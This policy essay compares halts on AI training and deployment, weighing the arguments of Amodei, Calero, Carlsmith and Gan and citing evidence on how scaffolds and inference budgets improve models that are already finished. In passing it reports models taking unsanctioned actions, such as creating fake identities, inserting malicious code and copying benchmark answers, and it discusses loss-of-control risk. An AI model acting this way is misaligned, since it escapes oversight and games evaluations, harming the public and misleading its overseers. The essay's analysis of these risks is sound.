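Laws that can halt AI mostly act on deployment, especially release to the public. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict the sale of a general-purpose model or require its developer to withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

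The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the summer's hacks by AI agents. Whether it covers models that a company uses only internally is less clear. The preamble exempts purely internal models from the duties on general-purpose models, but it also states that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant duties.

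The June order showed that US export controls can take a model off the market with almost no notice. President Trump also signed an executive order that month creating a framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Developers' participation is voluntary, and AP reported at the start of July that the framework was not finished.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that would go further, though neither is law. Each would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would mainly restrict release, by requiring approval before a company released an advanced model. That requirement alone would not stop a company from using an unapproved model in its own research. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closer to limiting training because it would let the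 government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Amodei's proposed legislation would let the government block commercial releases, internal deployment and frontier training if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The government could also stop models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. This may be a response to the government's June order to Anthropic, which came with little documentation.

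Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but doubts that any process could prevent disputes, because the science of measuring AI risk is still too weak. Lifland would rather limit the amount of computing, which an auditor can count, that companies use for AI research. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's overall standard of safety far too low.

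A real halt may not fit a single category. Anthropic's November measures, for example, limited some training and some deployment while the rest continued. The table gives a clearer case for each combination.

| | Deployment on | Deployment off |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on** | Ordinary business: Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in autumn 2026, with its next pretraining run planned for November | The June 2026 export order: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for 18 days, but the order did not cover training |
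| **Training off** | The proposal by AI Futures Project that companies use all their chips to serve outside customers | The stricter treaty that Scher and colleagues think governments would need if they waited until models could advance AI research themselves |

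## Which risks each halt can reduce

The 2023 open letter, MIRI's draft treaty and the first option from AI Futures Project would all stop training and leave finished models in use. The case for that combination needs five premises:

1. The worst harms from AI require capabilities that the models now in use lack.
2. Those capabilities can come only from new large training runs.
3. Models already in use stay near their present level.
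4. Research during the halt does not store up gains that arrive all at once when it ends.
5. People use the extra time well.

If all five conditions hold, a training halt postpones the worst dangers, researchers spend the delay making AI safer, and everyone keeps the chatbots and coding tools they already have. If today's models are already dangerous enough, that danger remains. If capability can grow without large training runs, or old models keep improving, some progress continues despite the halt. If gains accumulate during the halt, much of the missed progress happens quickly once it ends. If nobody uses the delay to make AI safer, the same danger arrives later.

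Premises 2 to 4 are technical claims about how AI improves and are tested in the following sections. Premises 1 and 5 concern harm and time.

### Which harms need a stronger model

The four most common worries in arguments about slowing AI are misuse, loss of control, job loss, and AI speeding up AI research. The halts affect them very differently.

| | Training halt | Halt on outside use | Halt on internal use |
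|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Prevents stronger tools, leaves today's in place | Cuts off today's tools, except copied ones | Little effect |
| **Loss of control** | Stops the danger growing with each new model | Fewer agents loose in customers' systems | Fewer agents loose in the developer's own systems |
| **Job loss** | Limits which jobs AI could do later | Stops it directly, along with the benefits | Affects only the developer's staff |
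| **Faster AI research** | Stops new models but not necessarily research | Little effect, and may free up chips | Takes away the AI researchers |

Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. Premise 1 is already doubtful for this risk. Project Glasswing showed how quickly a current model can find serious security holes, and a criminal with the same access could have used it to look for holes to exploit. A training halt would not change what such a model can do. Withdrawing the model would cut off the criminal, unless he had a copy of the weights, but it would also cut off the people patching the holes. Amodei counts AI systems among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A general withdrawal would take models away from defenders but not from attackers who hold published or stolen ones.

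The case for premise 1 is stronger where the harm would be catastrophic. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero argues that most of the harm from catastrophic misuse comes from more capable models, not wider use of AI, so a tax on all use would miss it. The capability level at which a halt freezes models still matters. In the tenth essay of *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says the risk of an engineered epidemic may climb as AI spreads the relevant skills, and defences may not keep up. Carlsmith treats this as a reason to pause earlier, if anyone is going to pause.

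Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that are pursuing goals nobody gave them. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved models that the company was still evaluating, so a ban on releases would not have prevented it. Britain's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in cybersecurity tests, where it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project, and most of them came from Mythos 5.

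Today's models already misbehave, and the damage has stayed small mostly because their capabilities are limited. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of the two essays, makes this argument about the OpenAI agents. A more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused catastrophic damage, and Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to hijack computers across the whole internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July swarm did nothing on that scale, which supports premise 1. But Amodei wrote in September, so a halt that froze models this winter would freeze them close to that level of capability, and fairly small improvements during the halt might be enough for them to reach it.

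The economist Li Gan, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), distinguishes step risk from state risk. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. State risk builds up with every month spent at a given capability, because a model in use keeps getting new chances to do harm or be misused. A training halt removes step risk for as long as it lasts. It also stops the monthly state risk from rising, but the cumulative risk keeps growing. If today's models carried a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each month (an invented number), the total risk over a two-year training halt would be nearly 5%.

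Only limits on use reduce the monthly figure, and for this risk they have to cover use inside the company too. Holden Karnofsky's 2023 post *We're Not Ready* cited rules that restrict deploying language models but not training them as an example of "totally mis-aimed regulation". *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting both, with a hard cap on the computing used to train a model and a limit on how fast a system may run.

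Job loss barely depends on premise 1. If last year's model is good enough to replace a company's call centre staff, a training halt won't save their jobs. It would only limit which further jobs AI could take over. Withdrawing the models would stop the losses, but it would also take AI away from nurses who use it to write up notes.

AI-accelerated research is an indirect risk, because people fear what the research could lead to. It depends mainly on internal use of AI, which a training halt would not restrict unless it also covered small experiments. Calero estimates, mainly from one company in one year, that final training runs use only about a tenth of companies' research and development computing. If that is roughly right, halting only the large runs would leave most research computing running.

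### Matching the brake to the harm

Calero proposes both a hard cap and a tax because different harms respond to different measures. Misalignment and catastrophic misuse could arrive suddenly once models pass some level, so a hard cap suits these risks because it keeps everyone below that level. Unemployment should grow more smoothly with use, so a tax works better, since it prices out the least valuable uses first and raises money to help people adapt.

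The first brake would cap the computing each company may use each year for research and development. A tax would rise steeply just below the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one giant model. A company could earn a higher cap by making an approved case that it can handle faster progress safely. Calero would count any computing that a company controls and whose results help its research, including work bought from another firm.

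The second brake would be a tax on use that rises with the model's capability. A flat tax would charge the same rate for a nurse's note-taking as for a system that replaced the whole department. The rising rate is based on the assumption that more capable models tend to replace workers while weaker ones help them. Calero admits that the evidence could point either way and would introduce the tax only if the job market showed that AI was replacing workers. Open-weight models also limit how high the tax can go, because businesses will run free models on their own machines if it rises too far.

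Calero isn't sure that a slowdown is desirable now or ever will be. But if the two-brake scheme is right, halting training and halting deployment shouldn't be treated as alternatives, because they reduce different risks. A training halt would do little to protect jobs, and taxing chatbots would do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put nearly all the effort into how society uses AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* considers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and concludes that each calls for quite different remedies if AI is a technology like others than if it is a humanlike agent. They want governments to aim for resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For the fake bank emails, that might mean better mail filters and banks that refund victims quickly.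 In his slides on the essay, Narayanan's advice to policymakers is "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", and he expects the great effects of AI to unfold over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology implies that both halts are mistakes. A deployment halt would hold back the spread of AI, which they want to encourage, and they argue that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters much worse. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario by AI Futures Project in which AI takes over its own development within a few years.

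Some later evidence supports the view that AI diffuses slowly. For example, Ramp's customers were slow to leave older models. But diffusion matters much less inside an AI company. Anthropic can run agents for its own staff without waiting for a customer to sign a contract. Slow adoption elsewhere is a good reason to expect job loss to be gradual, but a poor reason to expect the same of AI research or accidents during testing.

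### What the extra time is for

Premise 5 has had a bad reputation, partly because of Amodei. In the September essay, he says the pause proposals of 2023 made little sense because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year could hardly act in the world, let alone deceive anyone. Studying them to prevent later disasters was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

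Amodei thinks current models now cheat, hack and hide things well enough for researchers to study those faults directly. An extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could therefore greatly reduce the risk, in Amodei's view, but Amodei still wants a slower pace rather than a halt.

Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough. AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years of slowdown to get the risk very low, even with AI helping on safety research. It would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement. If so many years are needed, premise 5 depends heavily on how long a halt can last.

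Carlsmith offers a way to judge when more delay is worthwhile. During a delay, people go on dying of things that a safe and very powerful AI might cure, and other catastrophes could strike first. About 0.75% of the people alive die each year, and Carlsmith puts the chance of a non-AI catastrophe that ruins humanity's future at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks entirely, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get.

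Carlsmith expects that for a few years, safety research would easily reduce risk enough to justify continuing the halt, though perhaps not for decades, because the easiest discoveries come first. The halt should therefore end when another year would reduce risk too little to justify the delay. Waiting for a formal proof of safety could do more harm than it prevents.

How researchers would spend the time also affects which halt to choose. Human specialists in alignment are few and slow, so Carlsmith would have AI models do much of the work. That takes a lot of inference and access to models good enough to help. A halt that switched off every model would leave researchers with much less to study and far less help, as would the rule that every chip must serve outside customers. The premise about time is therefore an argument for leaving deployment on, at least inside the laboratory.

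Calero argues that the timing of a halt also matters. Preparation is most useful in a "critical window", when models are close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to run realistic tests but have not yet reached it. A six-month pause well before the window mostly delays the window by six months without lengthening it. Calero prefers a slowdown that starts before the window and lasts through it, even though nobody can say exactly when the window opens.

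Staying in the window is also risky, because it gives thieves more time to steal the weights of a nearly dangerous model and other developers more time to build one. Calero thinks that lingering there without doing useful work could leave everyone worse off, but grants that a complete pause might still be right if the danger would arrive abruptly or without warning signs.

Some people reject a full pause regardless of its timing. In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The others are that AI has great benefits and can be built safely. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and compares the opposing view to a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

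Häggström answered two days later that if six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop, six waiting periods of 14 days would delay that model by 84 days. This overstates the delay in one way, because it assumes that nothing else advances during the waits, when researchers could carry on with the previous model. It also leaves out whatever safety researchers learn in those weeks, which is Amodei's reason for wanting them. But 84 days is far short of the year or two that Amodei says would make a real difference.

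Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, without waiting for competitors to do the same, and he supports the campaign for AI companies to stop unilaterally. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The two are therefore closer on principle than the tone suggests, and they disagree mainly about the odds. Häggström thinks Anthropic's plan will probably end in catastrophe, while Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small.

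Carlsmith's position lies between theirs. He would start now on building the means to stop, and decide later whether to use them. He argues that people who accept that humanity might need a long delay to survive, but still oppose any restraint, are in effect saying that "our plan is to die". He also lists ways restraint could do harm, above all by concentrating power in whoever enforces it. He rejects the idea that safety advocates should give up technical research to campaign for a ban.

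### Whether customers should give up some chips

All these arguments would leave customers' use of AI alone while research slows. Gan challenges that with a model of where the computing for extra safety research should come from. The model follows a single company through what Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), calls the takeoff period. This period begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

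In Gan's scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures come from an example by AI Futures Project. The company's computing power doubles every six months, with 50% going to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator then looks for the split with the lowest risk under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, a limit that stands in for a rival catching up.

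Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the model multiplies all later danger by e^(−S), so adding about 0.7 to S halves the danger from then on. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total danger over the whole period, so an H of about 1.39 gives a 75% chance.

Gan first takes the extra computing evenly from customers. Their share drops to 35.2%, safety research rises to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. Taking the computing early works better. The best schedule Gan found puts more than a third of all computing into safety research at the start and tapers back to 5% by the middle of the capability range. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, roughly halving H. Knowledge gained early reduces risk at every later stage, and customers give up chips when the models are weakest and the supply of chips is smallest.

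This schedule does not delay any capability. When Gan also let the regulator slow capabilities research, the best rule lowered the risk by less than one additional point, to 50.1%. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the schedule paid for by customers reduced the risk to 14%.

The result weakens the case for halting training while leaving deployment untouched, because nearly all the gain came from customers' chips and almost none from slowing research. Slowing research also hurts customers, since better models reach them later. In the model, each percentage point of computing taken from capabilities research delays the end of the takeoff by about three days. That delay is a large loss if customers could use the chips that research no longer needs once it finishes. If they could not, taking some of the computing from research is the better choice.

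Gan's result still doesn't support switching models off. The formula for danger doesn't depend on how many people use AI, so all the benefit comes from giving the chips to safety research. Gan also assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no computing of its own, partly because companies learn from studying their deployed models. Withdrawing those models would presumably end some of that learning.

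The model also does not show that a full halt is useless. To set how productive safety research is, Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the very start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. That is lower than 51%, but it is an assumption, not a result, and customers would lose far more from a delay that long than the 11.5% limit allows. The model also expresses premise 5 mathematically: if safety research taught people nothing, slowing down would increase the danger in the model, because the company would spend more months at each level of risk.

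The model's most questionable assumption may be that the danger ends when the takeoff does. The reasoning is that a very capable AI still under control can help align its successors. In a variant where the danger continues, an 11.5% rule with fixed shares leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%. Gan also assumes that a regulator can tell safety research from capabilities research, and that only one company needs regulating.

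The advice about where to get computing for extra safety work can also change. If society were willing to give up 69% of customers' services during the takeoff instead of 11.5%, slowing research as well would cut the risk from 30% to 21% or lower. The more seriously people take the danger, the better slowing research looks. Even at 11.5%, research becomes the better source of computing once it uses more than 64% of a company's total. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's own everyday use, so the research share could be below 64%. Taking the figure at face value, Gan concludes that the computing for extra safety work should come from capabilities research.

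## Gains from tools, agent software and longer running time on unchanged models

A training halt would fix the weights of the models in use. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that those models would also stay near their present level. But customers and staff would keep using them during the halt, and they could change the instructions, the tools, the scaffold and the computing spent on each task.

### How a finished model does better

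A bakery's till program might sometimes give the wrong change. If the owner pastes the program into a chatbot and types "fix this", the chatbot might repair it correctly about three times in ten.

Better prompting is the easiest improvement to make. The owner adds to the prompt two receipts the model got wrong and one it got right, and asks it to work through the sums before answering. A language model computes each new token from all the text before it, so a better prompt gives better answers from the same weights. Working in steps helps because the model can use its intermediate results to produce the answer.

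Tools make up for a model's weaknesses, such as long sums or knowledge of recent facts, and the agent software that supplies them also lets the model check its work. For example, a model fixing a shop's till program can edit a line, run the program on yesterday's sales, find that the change due is still a penny out, and try again. Most of the benefit comes from checking, because a mistake that would have ruined a single answer now takes only a few more steps to fix.

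The scaffold can also start several separate attempts. If each succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The owner benefits only if there is a way to pick out a successful attempt. Old receipts provide a good test for a till, though the true success rate there is probably below 83% because attempts by one model tend to fail in similar ways. Advice on whether to open a second shop has no such test, and choosing among five answers at random leaves the chance of success at 30%.

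All of this uses up the inference budget, which is the amount of computing, usually counted in tokens, that a model may use on one task. When the budget runs out, the work stops, even if the task is unfinished. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it needs help from the scaffold to use a very large budget. Many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the record of earlier steps with a summary so that the model can continue.

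### Pricing an improvement in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results on techniques like these. They call them post-training enhancements, meaning anything applied after a model's initial training that improves its performance.

One technique might add ten points on a mathematics test and another ten points on a general knowledge quiz, and nobody could say which was the bigger improvement. Davidson and colleagues therefore worked out how much more training compute would bring the same benefit, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

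1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would produce a score of p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 12 points to a model's score on some test, and a new scaffold adds 9. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is then 10^(9/12), or about 5.6, meaning that it raises the score on this test as much as training with about 5.6 times the compute would.

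The answer depends heavily on how much extra training improves the score. On a test where ten times the compute adds only 3 points, the same 9 points would equal a thousandfold increase in compute (10^(9/3)). A huge gain can therefore mean that extra training barely helps with a task. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900-fold for following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language tests.

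They sorted the enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost per use | Changes the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Learning to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | Unchanged | Yes, slightly |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times | No |
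| Scaffolding | An agent that gives subtasks to copies of itself | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times | No |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times | No, but somebody has to train the second model |
| Better training data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | Unchanged | Yes |

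Most of the enhancements in the paper had gains above 5. Fine-tuning, when needed, typically cost under 1% of the original training compute and sometimes under 0.01%. The paper cites an estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost about $50 million, 0.01% of which is $5,000. A training halt that covered fine-tuning would stop the enhancements in the first and last rows of the table but barely affect the middle three.

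Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and most of their figures are lower bounds. For instance, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator and a search engine, outscored GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so they reasoned that the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in it. They have little confidence in any single estimate, and they could not tell how far the gains add up when people combine several enhancements.

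Their examples are also old. Asking a model to reason step by step was worth a factor of nine or more in 2023, but developers now train models to do this, so asking probably adds little to the models that a halt would freeze today.

### Longer running time

Evaluators used to cap inference budgets with little concern, because older models lost track of what they were doing or got stuck after a mistake, and extra tokens mostly just added cost. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular, reports that this changed with models released from November 2025. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens on each hacking task, and the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after passing 10 million. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The average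 run at the 50 million limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60.

AISI and METR sum up such results as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. AISI uses 80% reliability. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time than the human.

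In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reported that the estimated horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A token cap has such a strong effect on the horizon because longer tasks need more tokens and are cut off first. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

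AISI estimated in February 2026 that frontier horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the 2.5 million limit. At that pace, a sevenfold rise would take about 13 months of new models. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives a faster pace for the past year, based on AISI's chart. It puts the doubling time at 67 to 91 days, so the same rise would take six to eight months. Either way, people can get much more out of a finished model just by paying for more tokens.

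The 14-hour figure is rough because AISI's tests were running out of hard tasks by the time it was published. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even at 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI had warned that horizons would become impossible to calculate reliably without the cap.

Another AISI study compares the effect of larger token budgets with the effect of newer models. AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated multi-step attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the 32-step network attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. Eighteen months of new models therefore improved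 results far more than a tenfold increase in tokens did. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a large budget, with one recent model's time horizon rising from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. A training halt would still let users run existing models on more tokens, but it would stop the arrival of models that make better use of them.

Large inference budgets may help more with hacking than with most other tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in fields other than hacking. They compared the budgets that published tests normally allow with much larger ones, using one simple scaffold and five attempts at each task under each condition.

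| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, work at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, repairs to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
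| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The programming results can be reconciled with AISI's report, which says that larger budgets raised performance on the same two programming tests by about 25%. That gain came from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and the usual budgets for those tests already cover most of that range. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

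The most important factor seems to be whether the model can find out that it is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit as many answers as they liked, and in one condition told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. Programmers can get similar feedback by running tests, and attackers on computer systems can see whether an attempt got them in, but someone working on an unanswered research question has nobody to tell them when they are right. This is one reason to expect that larger budgets would help attackers more than most users.

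### The same model in two scaffolds

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, ran nine models on nine tests, for a total of 21,730 runs. On several tests they ran each model in two scaffolds, a specialist one built for that kind of work and a generalist one meant to handle everything.

On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a set of 50 real software faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% with the specialist scaffold SWE-Agent and 34% with the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 fixed 46% and 12% respectively. Most of these scores come from a single run, but both gaps are 17 tasks out of 50, which is too large to be due to chance. The SWE-Agent runs also cost more, at $506 against $128 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $163 against $58 for GPT-5, so part of the gap may come from the larger inference budget.

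Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are similarly strong and the tasks are long. They note that six leading models finished within 4.9 points of one another on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They also cite an automated search that rewrote the scaffold around GPT-5.4 and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

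METR expected the same objection to its time horizons, which it mostly measures in two general-purpose scaffolds of its own. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares those scaffolds with Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running GPT-5. METR bootstrapped the results, resampling them many times to see how often the company's product gave the longer horizon. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples, so it was about even with METR's scaffold. Codex did so in 14.5%, so if anything it was worse. METR suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens, but giving it four times as many barely changed the horizon.

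METR thinks the products did no better partly because companies design them for people who check on the work. Although the runs had no user, GPT-5 in Codex ended many of them with a polite report offering to do more.

The strongest evidence that scaffolds have a small effect comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the test that Zhang and Xu's argument relies on. The paper tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6% in all three scaffolds.

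The scaffold's 0.3% is small, but the model explained only 2.7%. The task itself accounted for 32%, and most of the rest was variation from run to run. The model therefore explained about nine times as much as the scaffold on this test, but neither explained much. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

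### Why the comparisons disagree

Some of the largest gaps are probably due to a bad scaffold. OpenAI's o4-mini fixed 54% of the faults on the Princeton leaderboard in its better scaffold and 6% in its worse one, which seems not to have worked properly with that model. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make models look weaker than they are.

A nearly solved test hides differences between scaffolds. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the best system solved 99.4% of the tasks, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were already above 95%, so a better scaffold could add little. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, had more room to improve, and its scores varied by 7.5 points. Figures collected by Guo and colleagues show the same pattern over time. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 together ranged only from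 73.2% to 77.6%, and a scaffold of about 100 lines of code came within a point of the top. These results don't show whether stronger models need less help or the test is running out of hard questions.

Models also work better with the tools they were trained with. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, found that GPT models tend to edit files with one particular command, while Grok, xAI's model, has trouble when a file viewer shows line numbers. Gupta and colleagues built one simple scaffold, adjusted it slightly for each family of models, and matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 cases. An elaborate scaffold may therefore add little over a simple one that suits the model.

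The same agent software, or scaffold, can greatly lower one model's score without hurting another's. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce a scientific paper's results by rerunning its code. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, but 94.9% in Codex. Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent.

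Part of an apparent scaffold gain can also come from cheating. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the official solutions from the internet on 351 tasks it had "solved". Only 237 of those solutions held up once they blocked internet access. A scaffold that lets a model search the web can therefore raise its score without making it better at programming. The jump Zhang and Xu report for Opus 4.5 was on the unrepaired test, so some of it may come from copied solutions.

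Small samples can also exaggerate gains. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score on a customer service test by 26.7 points, but that was a difference of four tasks out of 15.

The choice of what to compare explains much of the remaining difference. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified with a method that psychologists use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of an exam. Across all runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold (the software around the model) for 38%, and the particular pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so for those models it is impossible to tell whether a good result came from the model or the scaffold. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds properly overlapped, the shares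 were 81%, 14% and 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 they were 88%, 8% and 4%.

Bulut's results are weaker evidence against Zhang and Xu's thesis than they appear. Zhang and Xu wrote that their thesis would be in trouble if scaffolds consistently explained less than models, but they restricted it to frontier models of similar ability. Bulut's runs cover three years of models, from very weak to very strong, and a wider range necessarily increases the model's share. The overlapping group also had only ten models and ten scaffolds, and the scaffold's true share there could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

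The narrower comparison is the relevant one for a training halt, because no stronger model would arrive and people could change only the scaffold. The direct evidence on recent frontier models is METR's null result, the gain of about seven points for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2, and a spread of one or two points for the two stronger models in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 study. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to expect a single scaffold to improve every model. The study tested four scaffolds with each of four models, in more than 52,000 runs, and found that the ranking of the scaffolds changed with the model and the task. Using more tokens did not reliably improve results.

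### What testers missed and what came later

When someone gets a better result from an unchanged model, either the model could do it all along or someone has since found a new way to use it. One way to tell is to ask whether a determined user could have got the same result on the day of release.

The first published CORE-Bench score for Opus 4.5 understated what the model could do. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that the Princeton team had run the model in the CORE-Agent scaffold. Within about a week, Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, sent them a scaffold built on Claude Code that did far better with the same model. The team checked the result, corrected some grading errors and declared the test solved.

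This is an elicitation gap, the difference between what a model did in testing and what its weights allow. AISI's 14 hours mostly reflects this gap, since anyone with a few dollars to spend on a task could have used 50 million tokens from the start. AISI says that if a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound.

The scaffold that an automated search built for GPT-5.4 belongs on the other side, because nobody had it when the model came out. Lower prices belong there too. A government can afford a run that costs $1,000, and a teenager can afford the same run when it costs $10, even though the model's best possible performance has not changed.

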